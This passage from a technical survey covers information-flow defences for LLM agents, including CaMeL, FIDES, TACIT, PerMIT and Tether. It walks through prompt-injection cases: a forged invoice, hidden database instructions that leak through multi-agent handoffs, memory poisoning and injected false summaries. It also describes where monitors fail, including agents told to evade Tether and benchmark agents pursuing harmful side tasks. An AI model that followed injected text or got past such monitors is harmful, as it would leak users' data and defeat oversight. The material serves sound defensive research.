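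Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute such worst-case bounds while the agent works. Their monitor records how each command passes on sensitive data. Copying a file preserves its risk, merging two files combines their risks, and redaction reduces the risk unless it fails. Computing the exact worst case requires considering every combination of facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track probabilities only for single facts and pairs of facts, and prove that the resulting bound is never lower than the true worst case.

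Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their method on 197 sequences of shell commands, with a limit of 50% on the risk. It blocked every sequence whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and no others. A method that assumed independence blocked only 83% of the sequences over the limit, even when it used the most pessimistic failure rate for each tool. But the researchers generated the detector probabilities at random, and they excluded the more complex sequences because the exact answer took too long to compute. The experiment shows that their bound is accurate for short sequences, but it does not measure how well real detectors find personal data.

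They acknowledge that on long runs the bound can rise to 100%, even if each individual risk is tiny. They also assume that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail. That is doubtful for the office agent, which reads mail from strangers. A company may measure a 2% failure rate on ordinary emails, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until the detector misses it. A rule about confidential files would be more reliable if the company marked the files when it created them, so that the monitor could follow the marks instead of guessing from the text.

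## Information flow: keeping secrets in and injected instructions out

Information-flow control gives each piece of data a security label that a monitor can track, such as "secret" for the payroll file. It derives the labels of new data from the data that went into it, and uses the labels to decide which actions are allowed.

Access control checks each request separately. The office agent is allowed to read the payroll file to prepare reports for the manager, and it is allowed to email suppliers. Cedar would permit both requests, so the agent could paste the salaries into a message to Hallam Paper. Isolation can miss this kind of leak too. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private file and then calls a cloud model. Its sandbox permits both steps, so it doesn't stop the agent from sending the file's data to the model.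 If data is labelled, the company can block messages that draw on payroll data without banning all outside mail.

### Labels and joins

The simplest labels for secrecy are "public" and "secret", and the simplest for trustworthiness are "trusted" and "untrusted". The symbol ⊑ means that data with the label on the left may flow to a place with the label on the right:

> public ⊑ secret
>
> trusted ⊑ untrusted

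The secrecy rule forbids putting secret data into a public file, though public data may go into a secret one. The trust rule forbids letting untrusted text influence an action that requires trusted input, though trusted data may go into an untrusted document. *SPA* (2026) traces the secrecy rule to the Bell–LaPadula model and the trust rule to the Biba model, both classics of computer security.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A summary of a public price list and a secret contract is therefore secret, and text based on the manager's request and a stranger's email is untrusted. An ordered set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a join and a greatest label below both.

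A label can also list the people who may read a piece of data. For example, the manager and the bookkeeper may read the payroll file, and the manager and Hallam Paper may read a contract. Only the manager may read a summary of both. The join of the two labels is the intersection of their lists, because a label with fewer readers is stricter.

Information flow is hard to track through a language model because any part of the text it has read may influence what it writes next. The safe choice is to give its output the join of all the labels in that text. Once the office agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it proposes is labeled untrusted, including the payments it was supposed to make.

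### Noninterference

The strictest goal for information-flow control is noninterference. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two possible states of the company's data, and write *d₁* =ₗ *d₂* if they agree on everything public, though their secrets may differ. A program P satisfies noninterference for secrecy if, for all such states:

> if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then P(d₁) =ₗ P(d₂)

This means that changing the secrets never changes anything the public can see. If the agent ran twice, once with the real payroll and once with every salary doubled, the suppliers would have to receive identical mail.

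Trustworthiness requires sensitive actions to stay the same when untrusted inputs vary. The agent would have to make the same payments whether Friday's mail contained the forged invoice or the genuine one. That would rule out prompt injection, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job, because a $940 invoice should lead to a different payment from a $640 one. An agent that pays invoices therefore needs exceptions. Endorsement lets an action use a piece of untrusted data as if it were trusted, and declassification lets a piece of secret data go where only public data may go.

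### CaMeL: plan first, then read

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into a privileged model that chooses the actions and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), one of whose authors also worked on CaMeL, describes how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which data each value depends on. The quarantined model has no tools.

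For the manager's request to pay this week's invoices, the program might be:

```
for mail in mail_since("Monday"):
    bill = ask_reader("Find the payee, account and amount", mail)
    pay(bill.payee, bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The forged Hallam Paper invoice then goes through these steps:

1. The interpreter fetches the email and records that it came from outside. The privileged model has finished its program and never sees the email.
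2. The quarantined model reads the email, including the white text, and is deceived. It returns Hallam Paper, account 9035 and $980.
3. The interpreter records that all three values depend on the email.
4. Before calling `pay`, it checks the company's policy. If the policy says that an account number must not come from an email, the interpreter refuses the payment.

Without the policy in step 4, the forger gets paid. Separating the two models guarantees only control-flow integrity, which means the agent follows a plan based on trusted information alone. The forged text can't add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger, but it can supply false values to a step already in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a data-flow attack, and CaMeL relies on its policies to stop it.

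The guarantee also fails to carry over to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queries a database, another sends messages, and an orchestrator assigns tasks to both. Each of the three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no extra policies. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the hidden instruction as data. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the attacker.

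The paper's solution sends instructions and untrusted data to the next agent through separate channels. In its benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The failure was rare with CaMeL in these tests, but an attacker who knows how the agents divide the work can deliberately try to cause it.

### FIDES: labels that follow the conversation

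*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose its steps one at a time. FIDES keeps a label for the planner's whole conversation. If a tool returns data that would make this label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the data. It can also read the variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on the data's label, and the policy may block later actions.

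In the forged invoice example, the planner receives only a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.body`. If it opens the variable, its conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted decisions for payments blocks every payment from then on. If it has the isolated model extract the account number instead, the conversation stays trusted, but the number remains untrusted. The company can require a trusted account number for `pay` while accepting untrusted message text for `send_message`.

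FIDES can also let a little untrusted information through. The planner can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. The label records the answer's type as well as its origin, so a policy can accept a choice from a list where it would reject free text. The planner could ask which of the bookkeeper's approved suppliers sent the invoice, then look up that supplier's account itself. The forger might still get the wrong approved supplier paid, but he couldn't introduce account 9035.

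According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the FIDES team, the main difference between the two systems is that FIDES can make a new plan after reading a tool's result, though under a stricter label, and CaMeL can't. In CaMeL, untrusted data can at most select among branches that the program already contains. If the manager asks the agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, a program written before anyone has read the list is very unlikely to contain the right steps.

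Both systems trust the planner. FIDES can allow a message that leaks a secret if the planner decided to send it in a trusted conversation, on the assumption that the leak is then intentional. This assumption is reasonable if the planner is honest and the danger comes from text written by strangers, but FIDES gives much less protection against a model with harmful goals of its own.

### Tracked capabilities

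Odersky and colleagues treat the agent's model as a possible attacker. In their system, TACIT, the agent acts only by submitting programs in the language Scala. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could leak protected data. The data sits in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but only if the function is pure, meaning that it can't write files, send messages or have any other effect:

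```
val payroll = readClassified("payroll.csv")
payroll.map(text => total(text))     // accepted
payroll.map(text => mail.send(text)) // rejected
```

The accepted line returns a `Classified` result, so the total stays protected. The compiler rejects the other line because the function uses `mail`, a capability that permits sending messages. As in seL4, a program can't forge a capability, but here the compiler also tracks which functions hold one. If the agent prints the total, the user sees the number but the agent receives only asterisks. For tasks such as summarizing, TACIT can pass protected text to a separate model that the company trusts, and the summary comes back protected.

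Odersky and colleagues tested this with two models on a project folder containing secret keys and documents. Each model went through 131 trials, including 11 in which the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. With the wrapper, neither model revealed any secrets. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax revealed them in eight of the 11 trials in which the user tried to obtain them.

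The proofs behind TACIT are incomplete. Researchers have machine-checked the soundness of the basic type system that tracks capabilities, but Odersky and colleagues say no one has yet proved that TACIT's restricted form of Scala delivers the promised protection. The compiler, the capability library and the trusted model are in the trusted computing base. If the agent is allowed to start an ordinary command-line program, the guarantee doesn't cover what that program does.

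### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office-like tasks in four simulated settings (workspace, travel, banking and Slack), with 36 attacker goals that researchers can plant in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed. Costa and colleagues measured the first three rows without attacks. The figures for CaMeL and TACIT come from Odersky and colleagues, who took CaMeL's from its designers and included no undefended agent. These figures probably describe agents under attack, because they correspond to whole numbers of attack trials (1.4% in travel is two of 140), so they are not directly comparable with the first three rows.

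| System | Model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| CaMeL | o4-mini-high | 81.4 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| TACIT | o4-mini-high | 52.9 | 68.6 | 59.0 | 47.6 |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.4 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
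| TACIT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5 | 64.3 | 56.9 | 40.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same label checks. Averaged over the four settings, GPT-4o completed about 84% of tasks without a defence, 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES. The policy is meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is how a prompt injection works. A stronger model, o1, used FIDES's variables better and completed 16% more tasks with FIDES than the basic agent did under the same checks.

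In the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks on GPT-4o succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with FIDES and its policy checks. With the variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and then continuing the task. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had misjudged. The labels also favoured the defence, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to decide which data to distrust before it knows where an attack will come from.

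CaMeL and TACIT each let through one of 963 attacks with o4-mini-high and none of 963 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. TACIT's failure came from an attack that planted a recommendation for hotel B in the reviews of hotel A. The agent booked hotel A as asked but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of hotel B as a success for the attacker.

CaMeL makes an agent slower and increases its token use. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence, measured both on AgentDojo under attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL used about 127,000 input tokens per task, compared with 12,000 for the undefended agent, and took 165 seconds instead of 11. With Llama 3.3 70B, it used about four times as many input tokens as the undefended agent and took seven times as long. Costa and colleagues give no token counts for FIDES, but say that querying the isolated model adds tokens and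 delay, and that they haven't optimised the design.

AgentDojo is becoming less useful as a security test. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every attack in a selection of existing benchmark cases, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% succeeded with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a defence without a comparable guarantee, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 cases, and CaMeL's 2.5% could be a single attack.

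Stronger models may reduce the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the best ones. With TACIT, writing typed Scala programs did little harm to performance on two other benchmarks. Three models' completion rates on customer-service tasks were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems, compared with 43.3%. However, the TACIT comparisons mainly measure the effect of writing Scala, not of enforcing a strict policy on secrets.

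Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison between undefended and defended agents, in which the undefended agent carries out every sensitive action as if a person had approved it, while the defended agent gets no human help. Many commercial agents do ask for approval before sensitive actions, and labels make some of these requests unnecessary. On AgentDojo, even a basic system of labels reduced the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and policies. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when neither had human help, and it reduced the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.9.

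### A false summary

The forger also asked the agent to leave his payment out of the summary. This request never reaches the privileged model, but it does reach the quarantined model that writes the summary, which may comply. If it does, the manager receives a false report, yet neither CaMeL nor FIDES has broken its guarantee, because no secret leaks and no forbidden action takes place.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an email containing an instruction for the isolated model to produce an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the content of a message to be trusted, but this would stop the agent from mailing any summary of outside email, even an accurate one. Their count of zero successful injections excludes attacks that only change a text, so it doesn't cover this case. The company can avoid the problem for payments by taking the list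 from the payment check's own records. If the manager wants to know what is in a supplier's letter, some model has to read it, and the label on the model's summary shows only that the summary may be wrong.

### Secrets revealed by a choice

Suppose an agent's program contains this step:

```
if salary > 50000:
    send_message("supplier", "We will pay on Thursday")
else:
    send_message("supplier", "We will pay on Friday")
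```

Neither message contains the salary, but a supplier who knows the program learns whether the salary is above $50,000. This is an implicit flow. An attacker who could get answers to 17 such questions could determine any salary below $131,072 to the dollar, because 2^17 = 131,072.

The theorem for FIDES doesn't rule this out. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect on the company's data of the tool calls in one particular run. Explicit secrecy requires:

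> if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

A step that mails out the payroll file breaks this rule, because different salaries would produce different mail. The message about Thursday satisfies it, because its words are the same whatever the salary is. The rule doesn't cover what an observer learns from which step the agent took, and the model doesn't include timing.

Costa and colleagues consider this a practical compromise. They argue that to guarantee noninterference, an agent would essentially have to stop using any tool with publicly visible results once it had used one that might read secrets. Web browsers and the phone-monitoring system TaintDroid make the same compromise. If the planner wrote the program honestly and no attacker chose the question, the leak may be small. But the answer types in FIDES don't limit the total leak. The join of two yes-or-no labels is a yes-or-no label, so 17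 yes-or-no answers combined carry the same type label as one.

TACIT is stricter here. The agent's program can compare a protected salary with $50,000 only inside a pure function, which can't send anything. The result is also protected, so the program can't use it to choose between the two messages. Odersky and colleagues concede that an agent could still leak a bit by making the calculation take longer for high salaries.

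### Release after approval

Some secrets have to leave the company. The bookkeeper must send salary figures to the tax office, so someone has to declassify them. One safeguard, called robust declassification, lets the agent release secret data only if the decision to do so came from trusted text, so a stranger's email can't trigger the release. FIDES can enforce this, but an honest agent can still misunderstand what the manager wanted to release.

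Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia to let the user endorse untrusted data, but deliberately left out declassification. A user who has read an email containing ten harmless tasks can endorse it once instead of approving ten separate actions. But Kolluri and colleagues think that whether a secret should be revealed usually depends on who will receive it and why. For example, salary figures that are fine to send to the tax office shouldn't also go to Hallam Paper. Prudentia therefore asks the user about each release.

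A system can also let a model decide whether to release information. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares the protected records with a proposed message and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The system still tracks labels deterministically, but the release decision is not deterministic. The paper reports very low leakage and acknowledges that the model's mistakes could reveal private data.

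### PerMIT and persistent memory

An agent with permanent memory can act on an injection long after reading it. Suppose the forged invoice contains the sentence "Hallam Paper's new account is 9035", and the agent saves it as a useful fact. A month later, the manager asks it to pay Hallam Paper, and the agent looks up the account in its notes. If the system no longer has a record of where the note came from, it may treat the forger's claim as company knowledge.

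*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats all outside text as untrusted, however long it stays in memory. As in CaMeL, a quarantined model can search this text, while the planner sees only opaque references to it. If the planner tries to pay account 9035, a confirmation gate shows the exact account number, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another model then accepts or rejects the number. Unlike CaMeL's planner, PerMIT's can change its plan after reading endorsed data.

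Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design:

- Action integrity: every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one the user typed, exactly as typed, or one the user endorsed, exactly as displayed, for that tool.
- Reasoning integrity: take two runs that start with the same trusted data and have the same user inputs, the same random choices and the same schedule, but different untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent does the same things in both.

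The reasoning theorem guarantees noninterference except for whatever passes through the gate's display. Both theorems assume that the system labels data correctly by source, that stored entries don't change, and that the display is accurate. They treat an endorsed value as trusted even if the person who endorsed it was deceived.

Lean has checked the core of both theorems for a single user. A further result, about a community that shares its memory, has only a proof on paper. There, an entry becomes available without further confirmation once enough users have endorsed it. Jiang and colleagues prove that as the community grows, the risk of accepting poisoned entries or wrongly removing good ones falls, without increasing the work per user. The proof depends on assumptions about how accurate the reviewers are and how many identities an attacker controls. A simulation of five billion attempts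 to promote an entry matched the result, but it can't show whether real reviewers and attackers fit the assumptions. Jiang and colleagues currently provide the Lean files only on request.

Jiang and colleagues ran tests with Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants an instruction in memory for a later session. No attacks succeeded in these tests when the agent's own model or a small separate model made the decisions at the gate.

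A PerMIT endorsement covers one exact value for one tool, but it isn't limited to a particular task, time or combination of values. Suppose the manager confirms account 9035 for a $40 refund, and later confirms $980 for a payment to a different supplier. If the agent then pays $980 to account 9035, the theorem still holds because both values have been endorsed for the `pay` tool, even though nobody approved that payment.

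## From a tool call to its real effects

Labels can follow data only if the monitor has information about what each action reads and where it puts the result. Other rules depend on similar information. The monitor checks a description of an action, but harm comes from what the action does. The action-model premise holds only if the description matches the action's real effects.

The arguments of a payment call mostly describe its real effects. If the agent proposes `pay("Hallam Paper", 900)`, the layer can read the payee and the amount, and the call does little except move that money. The arguments don't specify the currency, the account behind the name or what happens if the agent sends the call twice, but the company can settle these once, when it builds the tool.

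The text of the shell command `python report.py` shows only that a program will run, and that program may add up the week's invoices or delete them. Reading the script helps, but its effects can also depend on the folder it starts from and the files it finds there. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line script that a language model writes to clean up the folder containing it. The script first works out the folder's name. When a user starts it from certain places, this step produces an empty name, and the script deletes everything the user has permission to delete.

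Common safeguards show only part of what such a command does. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) distinguishes a guard, which checks a command before it runs, from a sandbox, which restricts it while it runs. The guard can check only the command's text, while the sandbox controls which folders the command can reach and whether it can access the network. Neither can detect whether the file that a permitted command is about to upload contains last month's salaries.

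### Running the command before deciding

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a monitor that doesn't try to predict a command's effects from its text. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, published it in November 2026. For each command the agent proposes, Tether does the following:

1. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system. The command reads the real files, but all its changes go into a temporary folder.
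2. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for instance to open a file or contact another computer. A proxy holds back each outgoing web request.
3. It translates these records into a sequence of abstract actions. There are eleven: read, write, create, delete, copy, concatenate, send, receive, upload, download and escalate privilege.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks each abstract action against the policy and updates the security labels.
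5. If the policy allows every action, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it throws them away. The proxy forwards or drops each request according to the same policy.

Programs in any language have to use system calls to open files and reach the network, so Tether can monitor `report.py` without analyzing its Python code. Tether also blocks access to mechanisms, such as shared memory, that let a program move data without the usual calls.

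Sistla and colleagues illustrate the method with a company whose file `servers.csv` contains a sensitive inventory. The agent may read this file and may upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. The policy allows an upload only if the file's label is "public".

| Step | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload `report.txt` to GitHub | public | allow |
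| 2 | copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | sensitive | allow |
| 3 | upload `report.txt` to GitHub | sensitive | deny |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a monitor that checks only the command text would have to allow both or deny both.

Tether keeps a label σ(*f*) for the contents of each file *f*, and a label *T* for everything that has entered the agent's own context. Leaving aside the labels for a file's location, the main updates are:

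> read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
>
> write f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
>
> copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

Copying data leaves *T* unchanged because the data never passes through the model. The agent can therefore back up the payroll file and still write to a supplier afterwards.

Each copy passes the label on, so the rule about uploads works after any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an AWS extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to past events. Dogwood doesn't keep a label for each file, so its rules have to describe the chain of copies. With *m* operations that can copy data, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, which is 120 for three operations and four copies. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the inventory was read, but it would also block uploads of harmless reports.

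System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not what it did with the data in between, and no general method can always work this out. Tether therefore labels each file a program writes as if it contained data from every file the program had already read. If `report.py` reads the payroll file and then writes a list of stationery prices, the list gets the payroll file's label even if it contains no salaries. This over-approximation causes false alarms, but it avoids missing a flow between files whose reads and writes Tether has recorded.

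### What Lean proves about Tether

Four theorems concern the policy language as a whole:

- If one of a policy's own rules denies an action, adding more rules can't make the policy allow it.
- If a policy requires a second policy, it denies everything that the second policy denies, whatever its other rules are.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the security state unchanged. This state consists of the labels and the agent's privilege level.

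The last theorem covers only Tether's record of the labels, not the files themselves. Whether the files stay unchanged depends on the disposable file system.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy in their experiments. One is that if an agent starts without secret data, nothing labelled "secret" ever enters its context. Another is that secret data never reaches a computer outside the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. Like the proof for the weekly payment limit, they use induction and cover sequences of any length. They therefore support the policy premise more strongly than a solver query about one request does.

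Tether's proofs and running prototype use the same Lean definitions, so its policy engine doesn't have Cedar's gap between a proved model and a separate production program. But every theorem is about abstract actions, and nobody has proved that the preceding stage translates system calls into abstract actions correctly. If the translation missed the copy in step 2, `report.txt` would keep its public label, and the verified monitor would then allow step 3, as the theorems require.

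To look for such mistakes, Sistla and colleagues fuzzed the translation, testing it on randomly generated cases, much as AWS does with Cedar. Their program makes up a sequence of file operations, so the correct abstract actions are known in advance. It then writes a shell script to carry them out, choosing at random among the many ways Linux offers to move data. Tether runs the script, and the program compares Tether's decision and final labels with the correct ones. This can expose faults in any mechanism on the list, but it can't find a mechanism the researchers didn't think to include.

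The trusted computing base contains:

- the Linux kernel
- the system-call tracer
- the driver for the disposable file system
- the network proxy
- the translation into abstract actions
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

Linux alone is thousands of times larger than seL4. Tether also builds its isolation on `try`, a tool that Lamprou and colleagues developed to let people inspect a command's changes before accepting them. They designed it for everyday mistakes and state that it isn't meant to withstand a malicious program that knows about it. Tether adds tracing and a network proxy, and it assumes that an attacker may control every command. But it also assumes that no command can break out of the sandbox, which matters more against an attacker than against an accident.

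### The evaluation and its scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the benign runs, an agent does an ordinary system administration or software engineering task. In the attack runs, it also pursues a harmful side task. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They tested it with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

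| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
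| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

All these runs are "in scope", meaning every action ran in the foreground, the tracer could capture it and Tether had a model of what it meant. Some out-of-scope runs involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect but can't yet follow in detail. Others are what Sistla and colleagues call semantic attacks, in which every file and network operation is permitted but the content is harmful, such as a malicious change to code the agent was supposed to edit.

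Sistla and colleagues don't give the number of runs outside the scope. They report that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena need a judgement about content, and that a stricter policy could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% respectively by prohibiting background processes and database access. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all replayable runs or only of those outside the scope. If they are percentages of all replayable runs, at most 35.5% of those on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% on LinuxArena were in scope. The paper also gives no false-positive rate for the stricter policy, which would stop any agent that needs a database for its ordinary work.

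The 100% success rate covers only attacks that Tether can represent, so its value to a company depends on how many real attacks are of that kind. The benchmarks can't measure this, because an attacker who knows Tether's scope can choose an attack outside it. The scope also favours Tether in the comparison with Auto Mode. A language model can try to recognise malicious code in a permitted file, but the comparison left out the runs that would have tested this. Within its scope, Tether does have an advantage, since Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

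The experiment's figures are probably too favorable for two reasons. The researchers used a language model to help refine the policy, testing each version on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many benign ones. They also set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description, which a company would have to do for its own tasks. In addition, the 199 attack runs in MonitoringBenchHonest are less varied than one might expect from their number, because they cover only four harmful side tasks.

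The recorded agents weren't trying to evade Tether. In a separate test, Sistla and colleagues instructed an agent to evade it on ten tasks, while another model discarded any action outside the scope. The first version of Tether failed in 40% of attempts. The researchers fixed the faults they found, such as a type of file link that the tracer had overlooked, and the third version had no failures. Each failure had a specific cause that a programmer could fix, which is an advantage over a language model that errs unpredictably. But the first version failed this often even though its policy engine was verified, so Tether's security depends heavily on the unproved translation.

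Of the 74 benign runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven involved contact with hosts that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to block these runs. Tether blocked the other 17 because of over-approximation. A command that searches every file for a word also opens the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them all.

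A false-positive rate of 5% may still be a burden because real attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether caught every attack, out of 100,000 runs it would block 100 attacks and about 5,000 harmless runs, so about 98% of the runs it blocked would be harmless.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A disposable file system makes a trial run possible because the computer can discard the changes, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which also runs each command in advance and then asks an approver whether the user's task permits the observed effects. CAPER blocks all outgoing network access during the trial but reports each attempted connection, including the destination and the files the program had read beforehand. The approver can therefore see an attempted transfer before any data leaves.

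Tether lets permitted requests through while the command is still running, and decides on each one based on what the command has done so far. This can leave a task half finished. Suppose a script sends a permitted payment order, marks the invoice as paid in a local ledger and then tries to change a protected file. Tether discards the script's changes, including the ledger entry, but the bank already has the order. The agent may later see the invoice listed as unpaid and pay it again, unless the payment check keeps its own record.

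A local tracer also can't record what happens after a request leaves the computer. The system calls show that a program sent data to the bank's address, but they would look much the same whether the bank moved $9 or $900. Reading the request would help, but most web traffic is encrypted, and Tether's prototype decrypts it only for services that the researchers simulated. Even a readable request shows only what the agent asked for, and the bank's software determines what happens to the money.

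### Contracts for tools

For a remote service, the layer therefore has to rely on a description of what each tool does. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for servers to offer tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. It can also carry annotations, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as hints that the tool only reads data, takes irreversible actions, has no further effect if a call is repeated, or acts on outside services.

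These hints are a weak basis for a guarantee. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that under the MCP specification, an agent's software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a tool without annotations counts as destructive. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools and security information in only 7% of tool descriptions.

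A description can also be wrong. Let *D* be the effects that a tool's description declares and *R* the effects that the tool really has. A monitor that relies on the description can miss a harmful effect unless

> R ⊆ D

so that the tool does nothing undeclared. (Over-approximation aims at the same condition from the other side, by making the inferred set of effects too large.) Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call a tool inconsistent if it breaks this condition or if its main function differs from the description. One of their examples is a weather tool that also stores the user's queries, updates a profile and reports to an analytics service. They compared 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found 9.93% inconsistent. A language model made these judgements, so the figure includes its errors.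 Most of the inconsistencies were mismatches of function, especially tools that promised more than they could do. That makes an agent less reliable, but it doesn't by itself hide an effect from the monitor.

Tools could instead have contracts like those in Dafny. The contract for `pay` could guarantee that exactly the requested amount leaves the account once. *ToolGate* (2026) checks a precondition before each tool call and a postcondition on the tool's result. If the result fails the check, the agent doesn't use it and tries another tool. This works well when a search returns nonsense, but for a payment, the postcondition check comes after the money has moved and examines only what the tool reports.

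Somebody also has to write the contracts. *Contract2Tool* (2026) uses a generator to predict a tool's preconditions, effects and level of risk from the available evidence, but these predictions aren't proven. *Caruca* (2025) derives specifications for programs that run locally by running commands in a sandbox and tracing their system calls, which gives evidence only about the cases it tried. This method doesn't work for a bank's payment system, because the bank won't let customers run it in a sandbox.

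In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose requiring each MCP tool to carry labels that state its capabilities (such as reading, writing or executing), the confidentiality of its data and whether its outputs are trustworthy. The developer would start with a hazard analysis, a method borrowed from aviation and other safety-critical fields, to identify what each affected person could lose and which system behaviour could cause the loss. In their example, a user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

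From the hazards, the developer writes rules of four types:

- A blocklist forbids certain flows, such as private data going into an email.
- A mustlist requires certain actions, such as notifying everyone invited after a meeting moves.
- An allowlist permits safe actions without asking the user.
- Confirmation leaves doubtful or high-stakes cases to the user, for example when a tool can't tell whether a text contains personal data.

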